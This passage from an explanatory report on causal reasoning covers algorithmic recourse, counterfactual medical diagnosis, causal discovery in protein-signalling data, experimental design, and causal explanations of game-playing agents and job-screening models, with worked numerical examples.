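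Karimi and colleagues suggest several ways to proceed with partial knowledge. A lender could recommend only actions whose effects it can still identify, use experimental data, or calculate upper and lower limits for an effect. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models how recommended actions affect both applicants' features and their real outcomes, and tests its method on real and partly simulated data. But it still assumes that the lender has a structural causal model, and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work.

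### Circumstances that change before the next application

The counterfactual calculation keeps the applicant's unobserved factors fixed, but months may pass before she applies again. Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with a student who has failed an exam and can attend office hours before retaking it. Their equation is

score = X + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where X is 1 if the student attends office hours and 0 if not, and the other three factors are unobserved and vary normally around zero. The pass mark is 1. A student who did not attend scored 0. The usual counterfactual calculation adds one point for office hours and concludes that the student will pass.

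The student's ability will be the same at the second attempt, but stress and sleep may not be. If they are unrelated to their levels at the first attempt, the student's chance of passing after attending office hours is only 50 per cent. The same equation gives a chance of about 29 per cent without office hours, because the student may be less stressed or sleep better this time. The advice is still worth following, but it is far from guaranteeing a pass.

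Plečko and colleagues split each unobserved factor into a lasting part and a part that changes. If the changing part varies in the same way before and after the action, ordinary records show how scores will be distributed among people who follow the advice, but not how closely a person's old rank predicts her new one. The researchers describe this link with a number, τ. If τ is 1, everyone keeps their rank, as in the usual counterfactual. If τ is 0, the old rank doesn't help predict the new one, so the prediction is an average over similar people. A lender without better information can try several values of τ and see whether its advice still holds.

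To estimate τ, the lender needs what Plečko and colleagues call *recourse data*, a form of outcome feedback that records the same people before and after they act on advice. If a person's circumstances barely change in between, the lender comes close to observing both of her potential outcomes. The lender can also use the data to check whether the changing factors vary as they did before. They might not if, for example, people do better on a test because they have already taken it once.

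Such data cover only people the lender refused, and usually only some of those. The methods can correct for this if the decision to follow the advice depends on recorded features. They do not handle cases where the decision depends on something unrecorded, such as determination, which may also help people succeed.

### Costs that differ between people

Measuring effort as a share of a feature's range treats a $10,000 pay rise as equally hard for everyone, but a nurse on a fixed pay scale would find it harder to get than a consultant who sets her own fees. In the loan example, an applicant with generous relatives might find $5,000 in savings much easier to get than a $10,000 rise, although the formula ranks the rise as easier. The man in the German data may have no use for a loan that is $800 smaller if he needs the full amount to buy a car.

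Researchers can exclude actions that a particular person cannot take. Karimi and colleagues also let each applicant have her own cost function, but they leave the design of these functions to later research. Wachter and colleagues had already proposed giving people several different counterfactual explanations, since the smallest change is not always the most helpful. The applicant can then judge for herself how much effort each option would take, without a formula. But to use an option as advice, she still needs a correct account of its side effects.

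Comparing methods is difficult for the same reason. *RecourseBench* (2026), a software framework for testing recourse methods under common conditions, states that the right criteria depend on the context. It lets researchers change the dataset, the lender's model, the recourse method or the measure of success without rebuilding the rest. Its tests use four standard datasets and measure, among other things, how robust the advice is and how varied the options are. Datasets of this kind usually record each person only once, so they cannot show whether applicants who followed the advice later got their loans, or how hard they found the advice to follow.

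## Medical diagnosis with a causal model built from expert knowledge

Doctors know a good deal about which diseases cause which symptoms. Richens, Lee and Johri (2020), in *Improving the accuracy of medical diagnosis with causal machine learning*, tested whether a computer could use this knowledge to make better diagnoses. They worked for Babylon Health, a London company that used software for diagnosis and triage.

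Richens, Lee and Johri (2020) argue that a diagnosis should name the disease causing the patient's symptoms, which may differ from the disease the patient is most likely to have. In their example, an elderly smoker has chest pain, nausea and fatigue. Emphysema, a lung disease, is common among elderly smokers, so the patient may well have it. But it is unlikely to have caused these symptoms, and a good doctor would suggest something like angina, which is chest pain due to poor blood supply to the heart.

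### Three layers and the noisy-OR rule

The system uses a causal graph with three layers. Arrows run from risk factors, such as smoking, to diseases, and from diseases to symptoms. No arrows connect variables in the same layer. The graph covers hundreds of risk factors, diseases and symptoms, each either present or absent.

A team of doctors and epidemiologists supplied the probabilities. They took the frequencies of diseases and risk factors from epidemiological data. They set the strength of each arrow through *expert elicitation* (asking people with relevant knowledge for numerical estimates), drawing on several independent medical sources and doctors.

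If ten diseases can cause a symptom, there are 1,024 combinations of them, and no doctor could estimate the chance of the symptom for each. The *noisy-OR* rule reduces the task to 11 numbers. It assumes that each disease the patient has gets its own independent chance to produce the symptom, which appears if at least one of them succeeds. Let λᵢ be the chance that disease i fails to produce the symptom, and λ₀ the chance that all causes outside the model fail. The chance that the symptom is absent is then

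P(S = 0 | diseases) = λ₀ × Π λᵢ

where the product runs over the diseases the patient has. Suppose that angina produces chest pain in 50 per cent of patients who have it, emphysema in 10 per cent, and causes outside the model in 10 per cent of everyone. (These numbers are invented.) A patient with both diseases has no chest pain with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.405, so her chance of chest pain is 59.5 per cent.

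The rule implies that a single disease can cause a symptom on its own and that no disease prevents a symptom. It would be wrong for a symptom that appears only when two diseases occur together. Richens and colleagues accept that diseases probably interact in other ways too, but assume the rule is a good approximation.

### Ranking diseases by what a cure would change

The usual method ranks diseases by their probability given the patient's symptoms and history. Richens and colleagues instead rank each disease by how many of the patient's symptoms would disappear if it were cured.

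Take 10,000 elderly smokers, of whom 40 per cent have emphysema and 10 per cent have angina, independently of each other. With the strengths above, the noisy-OR rule gives these numbers:

| Diseases | Patients | With chest pain | Still in pain if emphysema were cured | Still in pain if angina were cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5,400 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Emphysema only | 3,600 | 684 | 360 | 684 |
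| Angina only | 600 | 330 | 330 | 60 |
| Both | 400 | 238 | 220 | 76 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,792 | 1,450 | 1,360 |

Of the 1,792 patients with chest pain, 922 have emphysema (51 per cent) and 568 have angina (32 per cent), so emphysema ranks first by probability. But angina ranks first by the effect of a cure, because curing it would end the pain of 432 patients (24 per cent), while curing emphysema would end it for 342 (19 per cent).

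Richens and colleagues call the score behind this ranking the *expected disablement* of disease D:

E_dis(D, ℰ) = Σ |S₊ \ S′₊| × P(S′ | ℰ, do(D = 0))

Here ℰ is everything known about the patient, and S₊ is the set of symptoms she has. The sum runs over every set of symptoms S′ that she might have after the cure, and |S₊ \ S′₊| is the number of her present symptoms that the cure would remove. The score equals the sum of each present symptom's chance of disappearing, so a disease that accounts for more of the symptoms tends to score higher. A disease that cannot cause any of them scores zero, however likely the patient is to have it.

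The score is a counterfactual quantity, but Pearl's abduction step is too slow for a graph of this size. The researchers therefore used a *twin network*, which joins two copies of the graph, one for the actual patient and one for the same patient after the cure. The copies share their unobserved factors and all variables that the cure cannot affect.

The noisy-OR rule also turns the counterfactual into ordinary probabilities. For one symptom the score is

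P(D = 1, S = 0) × (1/λ_D − 1) / P(S = 1)

In the example, 432 of the 10,000 patients have angina without chest pain, and 1/0.5 − 1 = 1, so the score is 432/1,792, as before.

The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both occurred. Among the 568 patients with angina and chest pain, 432 would have had no pain without angina, so the probability of necessity is 76 per cent. For emphysema, it is 342 out of 922, or 37 per cent. With one symptom, the cure score is the probability that the patient has the disease multiplied by this probability of necessity.

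Richens and colleagues also tried a second score, the *expected sufficiency*, which measures how many of the patient's symptoms would remain if every other possible cause were removed. In the example, the score is 28 per cent for angina and 22 per cent for emphysema, which ranks them in the same order as the cure score. The two scores performed almost identically in their tests.

### The test on written cases

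The researchers tested the rankings on 1,671 clinical vignettes, short written cases that each describe a typical patient with a particular disease. A separate panel of doctors wrote the cases independently of the model, and several doctors checked that each was realistic. The system then ranked all the diseases in its model for each case. The preprint, *Counterfactual diagnosis* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2019), reports how often the correct disease was among those at the top:

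| Number of diseases listed | Ranked by probability | Ranked by cure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 53.6% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 86.7% |
| 10 | 89.9% | 93.0% |

The cure ranking was only slightly better at choosing the first disease on the list. It helped more with the rest of the list, which doctors use to decide what else to test for.

Forty-four doctors also diagnosed at least 50 vignettes each, with an average of 159. They could list as many diseases as they liked, and the system returned a list of the same length for each case. The doctors included the correct disease 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for the probability ranking, 77.2 per cent for the cure ranking and 77.3 per cent for the sufficiency ranking. The sufficiency ranking scored higher than 32 of the doctors and tied with one. The difference was clear in the researchers' statistical test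 for only 24 doctors, of whom 20 did worse than the system and four did better.

Across all vignettes, the sufficiency ranking placed the correct disease higher than the probability ranking did in 24.7 per cent and lower in 1.9 per cent. Improvements were most frequent for rare diseases, occurring in 33 per cent of vignettes about very rare diseases and 29 per cent of those about rare ones, compared with 15 per cent of those about very common ones. A likely reason is that ranking by probability favours diseases that are common among people like the patient, even if they explain few of her symptoms.

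Both rankings used the same model, so the probability ranking also relied on expert knowledge of causes. The experiment measures the benefit of using a causal model to answer a counterfactual question. It does not compare expert causal knowledge with a model that learned only correlations from hospital records, such as the neural network in the pneumonia project.

### From vignettes to patients

Richens and colleagues chose vignettes because real records contain wrong diagnoses, which would make a correct system look wrong. Whoever writes a vignette knows the right answer, because they start from a disease and list symptoms it typically causes. But this also suits a ranking that looks for the disease that best explains the symptoms. Real patients, however, may have several diseases at once, forget to mention a symptom, or complain of something unrelated to their most serious illness.

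More than a third of the vignettes concerned diseases that the researchers classed as rare, very rare or extremely rare. A clinic that sees mostly common diseases will therefore probably have a smaller average gain than in the test, although any gain on a rare and dangerous disease may matter more.

The test also did not check the counterfactual claims themselves, because nobody treated a patient and observed which symptoms went away. High accuracy shows that the cure score is useful for finding the disease the author had in mind, even if some of the predicted effects of a cure are wrong.

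The researchers suggest that a doctor and the system together would probably be more accurate than either alone, since the system did relatively well on cases that doctors found hard. They left this to future experiments. One reason to test it is that the people who saw explanations in Wan and colleagues' study of employment counsellors made worse judgements.

In 2021 the researchers published an *Author Correction* (Richens, Lee and Johri, 2021) disclosing that they were all employees of Babylon Health. The original article had declared no competing interests. The researchers also released their code and the vignette data so that others could check the rankings. According to the preprint, Babylon was not using this model with the public at the time, so the results do not measure the performance of its product.

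### Two models that fit the same data

The chest pain example assumes that emphysema never prevents pain. Among patients without angina, 19 per cent of those with emphysema have chest pain, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. Under the noisy-OR rule, the 19 per cent who would have pain with emphysema include all of the 10 per cent who would have it anyway. If emphysema instead caused pain in 19 per cent of patients and prevented it in a different 10 per cent, the percentages with and without emphysema would be the same. Even a randomised experiment could not distinguish the two models, as with the money-management course.

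But for a patient with chest pain, the two models imply different diagnoses. In the second model, curing emphysema would end the chest pain of all 684 patients who have only emphysema. If nothing changes for the other groups, emphysema's cure score rises from 19 to 39 per cent, well above angina's 24 per cent. Doctors can reject the second model as medically absurd, but that judgement comes from their knowledge of the disease.

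Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, identify the same limit in using a causal model to explain a classifier. Their framework explains decisions about images in terms of understandable concepts, such as grey hair, instead of pixels. When someone changes one concept, a causal model determines which others change as a result, a second program alters the image to match, and the classifier judges the new image.

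The framework measures a concept's importance by its *probability of sufficiency*. This is the chance that adding a cause would have produced an outcome, given that neither was present:

P(Y = 1 under do(X = 1) | X = 0, Y = 0)

Necessity concerns what would happen if one removed a cause that was present, and sufficiency concerns what would happen if one added a cause that was absent. In the invented example, angina's probability of sufficiency is 50 per cent, which means that a patient with neither angina nor chest pain would have had a 50 per cent chance of pain if she had had angina. In Bjøru and colleagues' framework, Y is the classifier's output.

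They tried the framework on photographs of celebrities, using a classifier that labels people as young or old. For people without grey hair whom it labelled young, turning their hair grey had a 0.32 probability of changing the label to "old". The probability was 0.58 for men and 0.18 for women. The altered images with grey hair were of poorer quality, which may have contributed to the result.

The causal model makes a difference when changing one concept affects others. A second classifier labelled people as attractive or not. For young women without make-up whom it had labelled unattractive, adding make-up had a probability of sufficiency of 0.41 when make-up also changed how their noses and eyebrows looked, and 0.35 when the concepts were treated as independent.

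To get single numbers like these, Bjøru and colleagues had to choose among the equations that fit the data. With gender and age as the causes of grey hair, there are 16 possible rules for how one person's hair responds to them. They gave only five a positive probability, excluding, for example, rules under which someone has grey hair when young but not when old. One of the five is that a person never goes grey. In the fitted model, it applies to 77 per cent of people, because few celebrities in the photographs have grey hair.

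The researchers also calculated the range of answers from all equations that fit the data and the graph. For make-up, the range was 0.40 to 0.44, so the choice of equations hardly mattered. But they warn that when the observed situation is rare, the range can be as wide as 0 to 1. Two models that fit the data equally well could then give opposite explanations of the same decision, each with complete certainty. None of their examples had such a wide range.

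### Building and checking an expert's graph

An analyst can build the graph by listing the variables and asking experts, for each pair, whether changing one would directly change the other. Since a missing arrow is a strong assumption, the experts should give reasons for the arrows they leave out as well as those they draw. Asking them separately before they compare answers helps reveal disagreements.

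Questions about the strength of a cause are easier to answer as frequencies. The analyst might ask how many of 100 patients with angina, and none of the other diseases in the model, have chest pain. In the example the right answer is 55, but this includes pain from causes outside the model. Ten in 100 people with none of the diseases have chest pain, so the chance that angina fails to produce it is 0.45/0.90 = 0.5. An analyst who entered 55 per cent as angina's own strength would count the outside causes twice. Doctors may also overestimate the figure from experience, because people with angina often see a doctor only when they are in pain.

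Bjøru and colleagues used a large language model, a program trained to produce text, as the expert that decided the direction of the arrows in their causal graph. The final graph included an arrow from gender to smiling, which they concede may not be a true causal process. *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, describes their ability to reason about causes as debated, but reports some success in diagnosing nerve pain.

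Data can reveal some errors in an expert's graph. In a three-layer graph, two symptoms should be unrelated among patients who have the same diseases. If nausea is more common among the tired patients in such a group, the graph lacks an arrow or a common cause. The noisy-OR rule can also be checked against data. In the example, 90 per cent of patients with neither disease have no chest pain, compared with 81 per cent of those with emphysema only and 45 per cent of those with angina only. Under the rule, the share among patients with both should be 0.81 × 0.45/0.90, or 40.5 per cent. If it is 70 per cent in the records, the rule does not fit this pair of diseases. These checks need records with correct diagnoses. Even a graph that passes them may have arrows that point the wrong way, as may a graph learned from data.

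*Sensitivity analysis* examines how much an answer depends on assumptions that nobody can check. The analyst changes one assumption at a time and recalculates. In the example, angina stops coming first in the cure ranking if any one of these estimates changes as follows:

| Estimate | Value used | Value at which the two diseases tie |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with emphysema in whom it produces chest pain | 10% | 12.5% |
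| Patients with angina in whom it produces chest pain | 50% | 40% |
| Elderly smokers who have emphysema | 40% | 50% |

The first estimate is the most likely to cause a mistake, because few doctors could tell 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent by experience. A system that presented angina as the better explanation without mentioning this uncertainty would make the diagnosis seem more certain than it is. Errors in several estimates can also combine, so analysts often draw all the estimates at random, repeatedly, from ranges experts consider plausible and count how often the ranking changes.

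An analyst can test the arrows in the same way, by adding a hidden condition that makes both emphysema and chest pain more likely and calculating how strong its effects would have to be to change the diagnosis. Part of the difference between 19 and 10 per cent would then come from the hidden condition, and curing emphysema would relieve less pain than the model predicts. But somebody has to think of the condition first, because varying the strengths of the arrows the experts drew will not reveal a condition they all overlooked.

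## Learning a causal graph and revising it after interventions

Experiments can reveal causal links that experts disagree about or have overlooked. Sachs, Perez and colleagues (2005), in *Causal Protein-Signaling Networks Derived from Multiparameter Single-Cell Data*, used a computer to infer a causal graph of the signals inside human immune cells. They gave the program measurements and details of the experiments, but not the links already known. Biologists had mapped many of those over two decades, so the team could compare the inferred graph with an existing one.

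### Eleven molecules in 5,400 cells

T cells, a type of white blood cell, respond to their surroundings through chains of molecules that activate or inhibit one another, often by attaching a phosphate group to the next molecule. The researchers measured nine proteins and two fatty molecules, PIP2 and PIP3. They stained the cells with antibodies that bind to these molecules, and a flow cytometer recorded the amounts of all 11 in each cell.

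According to Karen Sachs's later slides, *Causal learning of biomolecular networks* (Sachs, 2016), the data covered 600 cells under each of nine conditions. Two conditions only stimulated the cells in a general way. The other seven added a substance with a known target:

| Substance | Main effect |
|---|---|
| β2cAMP | activates PKA |
| PMA | activates PKC |
| G06976 | inhibits PKC |
| U0126 | inhibits Mek |
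| Akt inhibitor | inhibits Akt |
| Psitectorigenin | inhibits production of PIP2 |
| LY294002 | inhibits PI3K, an unmeasured protein that helps activate Akt |

To measure a cell, the researchers had to fix it chemically, which stopped all its reactions. They did this 15 minutes after stimulation, so they have one snapshot of each cell and no record of how its signals changed over time.

### Several graphs for the same correlations

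Three of the proteins form a well-known chain in which Raf activates Mek and Mek activates Erk. Suppose a researcher had measured only undisturbed cells. If the chain is right, the levels of all three proteins correlate, but Raf and Erk are *conditionally independent* given Mek, meaning that among cells with the same level of Mek, knowing the level of Raf does not help to predict the level of Erk.

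Three graphs imply this pattern:

- Raf → Mek → Erk
- Raf ← Mek ← Erk
- Raf ← Mek → Erk

Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are *Markov equivalent*. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Inferring Causal Structure* (Zemplenyi and Miller, 2021) gives a simple test for this. Two graphs without loops are equivalent if they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes are not directly linked. The graph Raf → Mek ← Erk is not equivalent to the other three because Mek is a collider, so Raf and Erk correlate only among cells with the same level of Mek. Measurements of undisturbed cells could therefore rule out this graph, but even unlimited measurements could not distinguish between the other three without further assumptions about the equations.

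*Constraint-based* methods, such as the PC algorithm, look for conditional independences in the data. They start with a link between every pair of variables and remove a link if the two variables are independent, overall or given some of the others. They then draw the arrows that point into colliders, and any others whose direction follows from these. The remaining links have no direction. An early mistake, such as removing a real link because the sample was small, can cause others.

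*Score-based* methods score each graph, rewarding fit to the data and penalising complexity, then search for the one with the best score. Equivalent graphs fit undisturbed data equally well, so these methods cannot separate them either. The search also cannot try every graph. *Cyclic Causal Discovery from Continuous Equilibrium Data* (Mooij and Heskes, 2013) gives the number of possible graphs without loops for 11 variables as about 3.1 × 10²².

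Intervening on Mek would distinguish the three graphs. Changing Mek would change only Erk if the first graph is right, only Raf if the second is right, and both if the third is right.

### Seventeen arrows and one new experiment

Sachs and colleagues used a score-based method that changed one arrow at a time and kept changes that improved the score. They collected 500 high-scoring graphs and kept the arrows that appeared in at least 85 per cent of them. *Identifying significant edges in graphical models of molecular networks* calls this threshold arbitrary, and a different threshold could have produced a different graph.

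The final graph had 17 arrows. It included 15 of the 18 links that biologists considered well established, although one of these pointed the wrong way. The other two arrows ran from PKC to PKA and from Erk to Akt. Earlier papers had reported the first in rat heart cells and the second in colon cancer cells.

The researchers tested the arrow from Erk to Akt with a new intervention. None of the original substances had acted directly on Erk. According to the graph, reducing Erk would affect Akt but not PKA, even though Erk and PKA were correlated. They used small interfering RNA, which suppresses production of a chosen protein, to reduce Erk1, one of the two forms of Erk. Phosphorylated Akt fell (p < 0.0001), while PKA did not change detectably (p = 0.28). Reducing the other form, Erk2, did not affect Akt.

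This result is stronger evidence for the arrow from Erk to Akt than agreement with earlier papers would be, because the graph correctly predicted the effect of an intervention that was not in the data. But it supports only one of the 17 arrows, and Erk may act on Akt through molecules that nobody measured.

The researchers also repeated the analysis on 1,200 data points without interventions. The program found only ten links, could not give any of them a direction, and missed ten others. The smaller sample may explain some of the missing links, because accuracy also fell sharply, by 11 arrows, when they cut the full dataset to 420 cells.

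### Doubts about the reference graph

The protein data have become a standard test for new methods of learning causal graphs. Researchers run a method on the data and count how many arrows in the learned graph match a reference graph. This count is informative only if the reference graph is right, and there are several reasons to doubt that it is.

The reference graph has no feedback loops, but cell signalling has many. Sachs and colleagues suspected that they missed three links because their method could not represent loops. Mooij and Heskes point out that the Mek inhibitor strongly changed Raf, which should not happen if Raf affects Mek but Mek has no effect on Raf. Either Mek also influences Raf, or the drug acts on more than Mek. When they allowed loops, they found evidence for loops between Mek and PKC, between Akt and Erk, and between Mek and PKA. *RECLAIM* (2026), a method designed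 for noisy data with loops, found one between Raf and Mek. This loop fits known feedback from Erk to Raf, but scoring against the reference graph counts it as an error.

Most of the drugs changed a molecule's activity, meaning how strongly it influences other molecules, whereas an intervention in Pearl's sense, do(X = x), would set its amount. Sachs and colleagues dealt with this by replacing the measured amount of an inhibited molecule with "low" and that of an activated one with "high". Mooij and Heskes instead keep the measured amount and let the equations for the molecule's direct effects change. *Reconstructing Causal Biological Networks through Active Learning* reports that adding the data from the interventions did not improve the accuracy of the learned graph, and suggests that the unusual type of intervention is the likely reason.

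The measurements also have problems. Mooij and Heskes found that the first 848 values for Raf and Mek under the Akt inhibitor were identical to those under LY294002, which must be an error in the published data. They also found no visible dependence between Mek and Erk in the two conditions they plotted, although Mek is supposed to activate Erk. A method that removes links between independent variables could easily drop the link from Mek to Erk. Sachs's slides list hidden variables, changes over time and uneven measurement noise among the unsolved problems.

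Mooij and Heskes also found that their own graph fit the data much better than either the graph from the literature or the one Sachs and colleagues had learned. The graph from the literature fit worst. Mooij and Heskes had chosen their graph to fit these data, so it was bound to do at least as well as the others. Its better fit also does not show that its arrows are right, and they say that new experiments would probably be needed to test whether it predicts new interventions better.

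Researchers use different reference graphs. *Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) uses one with 17 arrows, and *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses one with 20. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) removes an arrow from PIP3 to another molecule, PLCγ, to avoid a loop. All three acknowledge that the real network may contain loops. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) concludes that the network learned in 2005 is not necessarily useful as a ground truth. A method's score on this test measures how closely it agrees with one version of the graph, so a method that finds a real loop can score worse than one that misses it.

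### Revising an explanation with ten outcomes

An analyst can give each candidate graph a probability and update it as results come in, rather than choosing one graph. For example, the invented phone company's records fit two graphs equally well. In one, moving (X1) causes missed bills (X2), and in the other, missed bills cause moves. The analyst might start by giving each graph a probability of 50 per cent.

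The city then demolishes a building, and ten customers have to move for reasons unrelated to their bills. This amounts to do(X1 = 1). If moving causes missed bills, each customer has an 80 per cent chance of missing one. If missed bills cause moves, a forced move does not affect bills, so the chance stays at 50 per cent. Eight of the ten customers miss a bill.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between the graphs by how much more likely this result is under the first than under the second:

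(0.8⁸ × 0.2²) / 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 6.9

The odds were 1 to 1 and are now 6.9 to 1, so the probability that moving causes missed bills is 6.9/7.9, or about 87 per cent.

This changes the explanation a refused customer would receive. Her causal Shapley value for the house move is 0.15 if the first graph is right and 0 if the second is. Its expected value rises from 0.075 (0.5 × 0.15) before the demolition to about 0.13 (0.87 × 0.15) after it. If only five of the ten had missed a bill, the first graph's probability would have fallen to about 10 per cent and the expected value to about 0.015. The marginal Shapley value is zero in every case because the model still ignores house moves. New outcomes can revise the part of an explanation that depends on the world, but not the part that describes how the model uses its inputs, which changes only if the model does.

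If the ten customers had chosen to move, the result would not have helped to decide between the two graphs. Under both graphs, 80 per cent of customers who choose to move have missed a bill, so eight out of ten is equally likely under each, and each graph's probability would have stayed at 50 per cent.

The calculation also compares only the graphs on the analyst's list. In a third possible graph, losing a job causes both moves and missed bills. A forced move would then have no effect on bills, just as in the second graph. If all three graphs start with equal probabilities, the same ten outcomes raise the first to about 77 per cent and lower the other two to about 11 per cent each. More forced moves could never distinguish between those two. The customer's explanation is unaffected, since the house move gets a causal share of zero in both, but the difference would matter to a charity deciding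 whether paying people's bills would keep them in their homes.

### Choosing the next experiment

Laboratory experiments take time and money, so it helps to know which would be most informative. Zemplenyi and Miller compare choosing an experiment to playing Twenty Questions, where the best question divides the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible.

In the same way, each intervention sorts the candidate graphs into groups that predict different results. The expected gain in information is the *entropy* of these groups,

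H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the total probability of the graphs in a group. Zemplenyi and Miller prove that the expected reduction in uncertainty approaches this value as the experiment includes more and more samples.

Suppose the three equivalent graphs for Raf, Mek and Erk are equally likely. An intervention on Raf would affect the other proteins only in the graph Raf → Mek → Erk, so it separates that graph from the other two, and its result has an entropy of 0.92 bits. An intervention on Mek is the better choice because its result differs in each graph and has an entropy of 1.58 bits. If earlier experiments had already ruled out the graph in which Mek causes both of the others, either intervention would provide one bit of information, and the laboratory could choose the cheaper one.

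With many variables, there are too many possible graphs to list. Zemplenyi and Miller's program draws a large sample of graphs according to their current probabilities, calculates the entropy for each possible intervention, and picks the intervention with the highest entropy. After the experiment, it updates the probabilities and repeats.

They tested this on a simulated network of ten variables with two values each. The program started with 1,000 undisturbed samples, then chose six interventions that each added 1,000 more. Over 50 repetitions, it reached a given accuracy with far fewer interventions than a program that chose at random. But each simulated intervention set exactly one variable, and the drugs in the protein experiment may not have done that. If a drug also affects other molecules, the groups are wrong, and an experiment that looks informative may point to the wrong graph.

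### Graphs proposed by language models

Experts can suggest a starting graph, and so can a language model, as in Bjøru and colleagues' study. These suggestions may be wrong, so it matters how much they influence the learned graph.

*From Guess2Graph* (2025) studies how an unreliable expert could safely help a method such as the PC algorithm. In its main experiments, the algorithm receives only a guess about which variables are linked, not the direction of the links. It uses the guess to choose which links to test and in what order, but the tests on the data determine whether a link stays. One experiment uses only 100 samples from the protein data, where a good order might help most because tests on small samples are often wrong.

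The protein data are a poor test of whether a language model can work out causes. The 2005 paper describes its graph in detail, and a public website offers both the graph and the data. A language model trained on these pages could list the arrows from memory, including any that are wrong, so matching the reference graph would not show that it could work out an unpublished network. A better test would be to have the model predict the result of a new intervention, as Sachs and colleagues did with Erk and Akt.

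An analyst can also treat the language model's suggestion as a starting probability. Suppose the model assigns a 90 per cent probability to moving house causing missed bills, but only five of the ten customers who had to move miss a bill. The probability falls to 49 per cent, so ten outcomes are enough to offset a confident mistake. But if the analyst gives a graph a starting probability of zero because the language model did not suggest it, no result can raise that probability.

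### Explaining an agent that plays a game

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an agent learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its actions affect what happens next, so its experience can include the results of interventions. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers on making such agents understandable. A few methods use causal models.

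*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes a structural causal model that Madumal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Its arrows are labelled with the agent's actions, so an explanation can trace what an action leads to. Experts must supply the graph, and the agent must have a limited set of possible actions. In 2023 Yu and colleagues extended the method by learning the graph with conditional independence tests.

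CausalXRL learns its graph from replays of a trained agent. Zhang and colleagues' main example is MicroRTS, a simple strategy game in which two players gather resources, build units and fight. The variables are numbers that experts consider important, such as how many barracks each side has. For every pair of variables, the program estimates how much a change in one affects the next change in the other, holding the remaining variables fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5 per cent of the estimates have the same sign. A second, local graph shows the strength of each effect at a given moment in the game. In one situation, the graph indicated that building barracks would lead to more long-range fighters, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units.

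To check whether the local graphs are faithful to the agent, the researchers used them to predict its next action. In a smaller version of MicroRTS, the graphs' predictions were right 86.0 per cent of the time, compared with 80.3 per cent for a decision tree. In CartPole, a much simpler task, the decision tree was right 94.1 per cent of the time and the graphs 91.4 per cent.

Eight experienced strategy-game players then predicted what would happen a few steps after a given situation. Each answered different questions with and without the local causal graph. Without it, they could look at earlier moments in the game and at Shapley values. They got all eight answers right with the graph and four of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. Even if all 16 answers had come from different people, a difference this large in either direction would occur by chance about 8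 per cent of the time.

The players mostly rated the explanations as clear, but one was confused by a loop in which having more heavy units meant fewer long-range units, and vice versa. The loop showed that the agent had to choose which to build, but the player understood this only after the experimenter explained it.

The study tested whether people could predict the game, which is possible even if some arrows are not real causes. The agent in the replays chooses its actions according to the situation, much as doctors choose treatments according to how ill a patient is. If it builds long-range fighters only when it is already winning, they may appear to weaken the enemy more than they do. Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by including elapsed game time, and they assume that the recorded variables cover everything else that matters. They also simulated one intervention by making the agent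 build more heavy units, one of which destroyed an enemy heavy unit as the graph had predicted. Researchers could test many more arrows this way, because in a game they can return to the same position and make the agent do something else.

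## Job screening: advice that can fail once the model is retrained

The recourse methods in the loan case assume that the lender will still use the same model when the applicant reapplies. But companies refit their models as new records arrive, and if many applicants have followed the same advice, the new records will reflect it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* examines this problem using the example of a company that uses a model to decide whom to interview for a programming job.

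In the company's past records, good candidates often have a master's degree in software engineering. Others taught themselves and are very active on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The causal graph has an arrow from the degree to programming skill and another from skill to GitHub activity. The company could advise a rejected applicant to earn the degree or to make regular commits (saved changes to code). Studying for the degree teaches the applicant to program, but a simple tool can produce daily commits without the applicant learning anything.

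*Improvement* changes the real outcome that the model predicts, in this case skill, while *gaming* changes only the prediction. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that turns away visitors if a model predicts that they are likely to have Covid. Getting vaccinated lowers a visitor's risk of infection, but taking cough drops only hides a symptom that the model uses.

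Research on *strategic classification* studies people who change their inputs to get a better decision, and mostly looks for models that make such gaming less rewarding. When a company offers recourse, it may itself be recommending the gaming.

### Two kinds of advice and one retraining

Suppose that half of 1,000 applicants have the degree. Of those with it, 80 per cent are skilled, compared with 20 per cent of those without it. On GitHub, 90 per cent of skilled and 10 per cent of unskilled applicants are active. These invented figures give four groups:

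| Degree | Active on GitHub | Applicants | Skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 370 | 360 (97%) |
| Yes | No | 130 | 40 (31%) |
| No | Yes | 130 | 90 (69%) |
| No | No | 370 | 10 (3%) |

The company interviews people whose chance of being skilled is at least 50 per cent, so it interviews everyone who is active and no one else.

The company then tells all 500 rejected applicants to make more commits, and they all install the tool, which doesn't change their skill. Suppose the company tests their programming when they reapply, adds the results to its 1,000 old records and refits the model. The data now include 500 records of active people without a degree, of whom 100 (20 per cent) are skilled, so the new model rejects this group. The 370 people without a degree who followed the advice have gained nothing. The new model would also reject self-taught programmers whose activity is genuine,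 although the old model accepted them.

The 130 graduates who used the tool do get interviews, because 400 of the 500 active graduates in the new data are skilled. Commits therefore still help applicants with a degree.

Suppose the company instead advises the 370 inactive applicants without a degree to earn one. Ten of them are already skilled. If the degree causes the whole difference between 80 and 20 per cent, and never makes anyone worse at programming, it makes 60 of every 80 unskilled people skilled, or 270 of the other 360 applicants. By the same reasoning, 240 of these 270 (eight in nine) become active on GitHub. In the retraining data, 600 of the 610 active graduates are skilled, so the retrained model accepts all 240. It rejects the remaining 130, who are still inactive.

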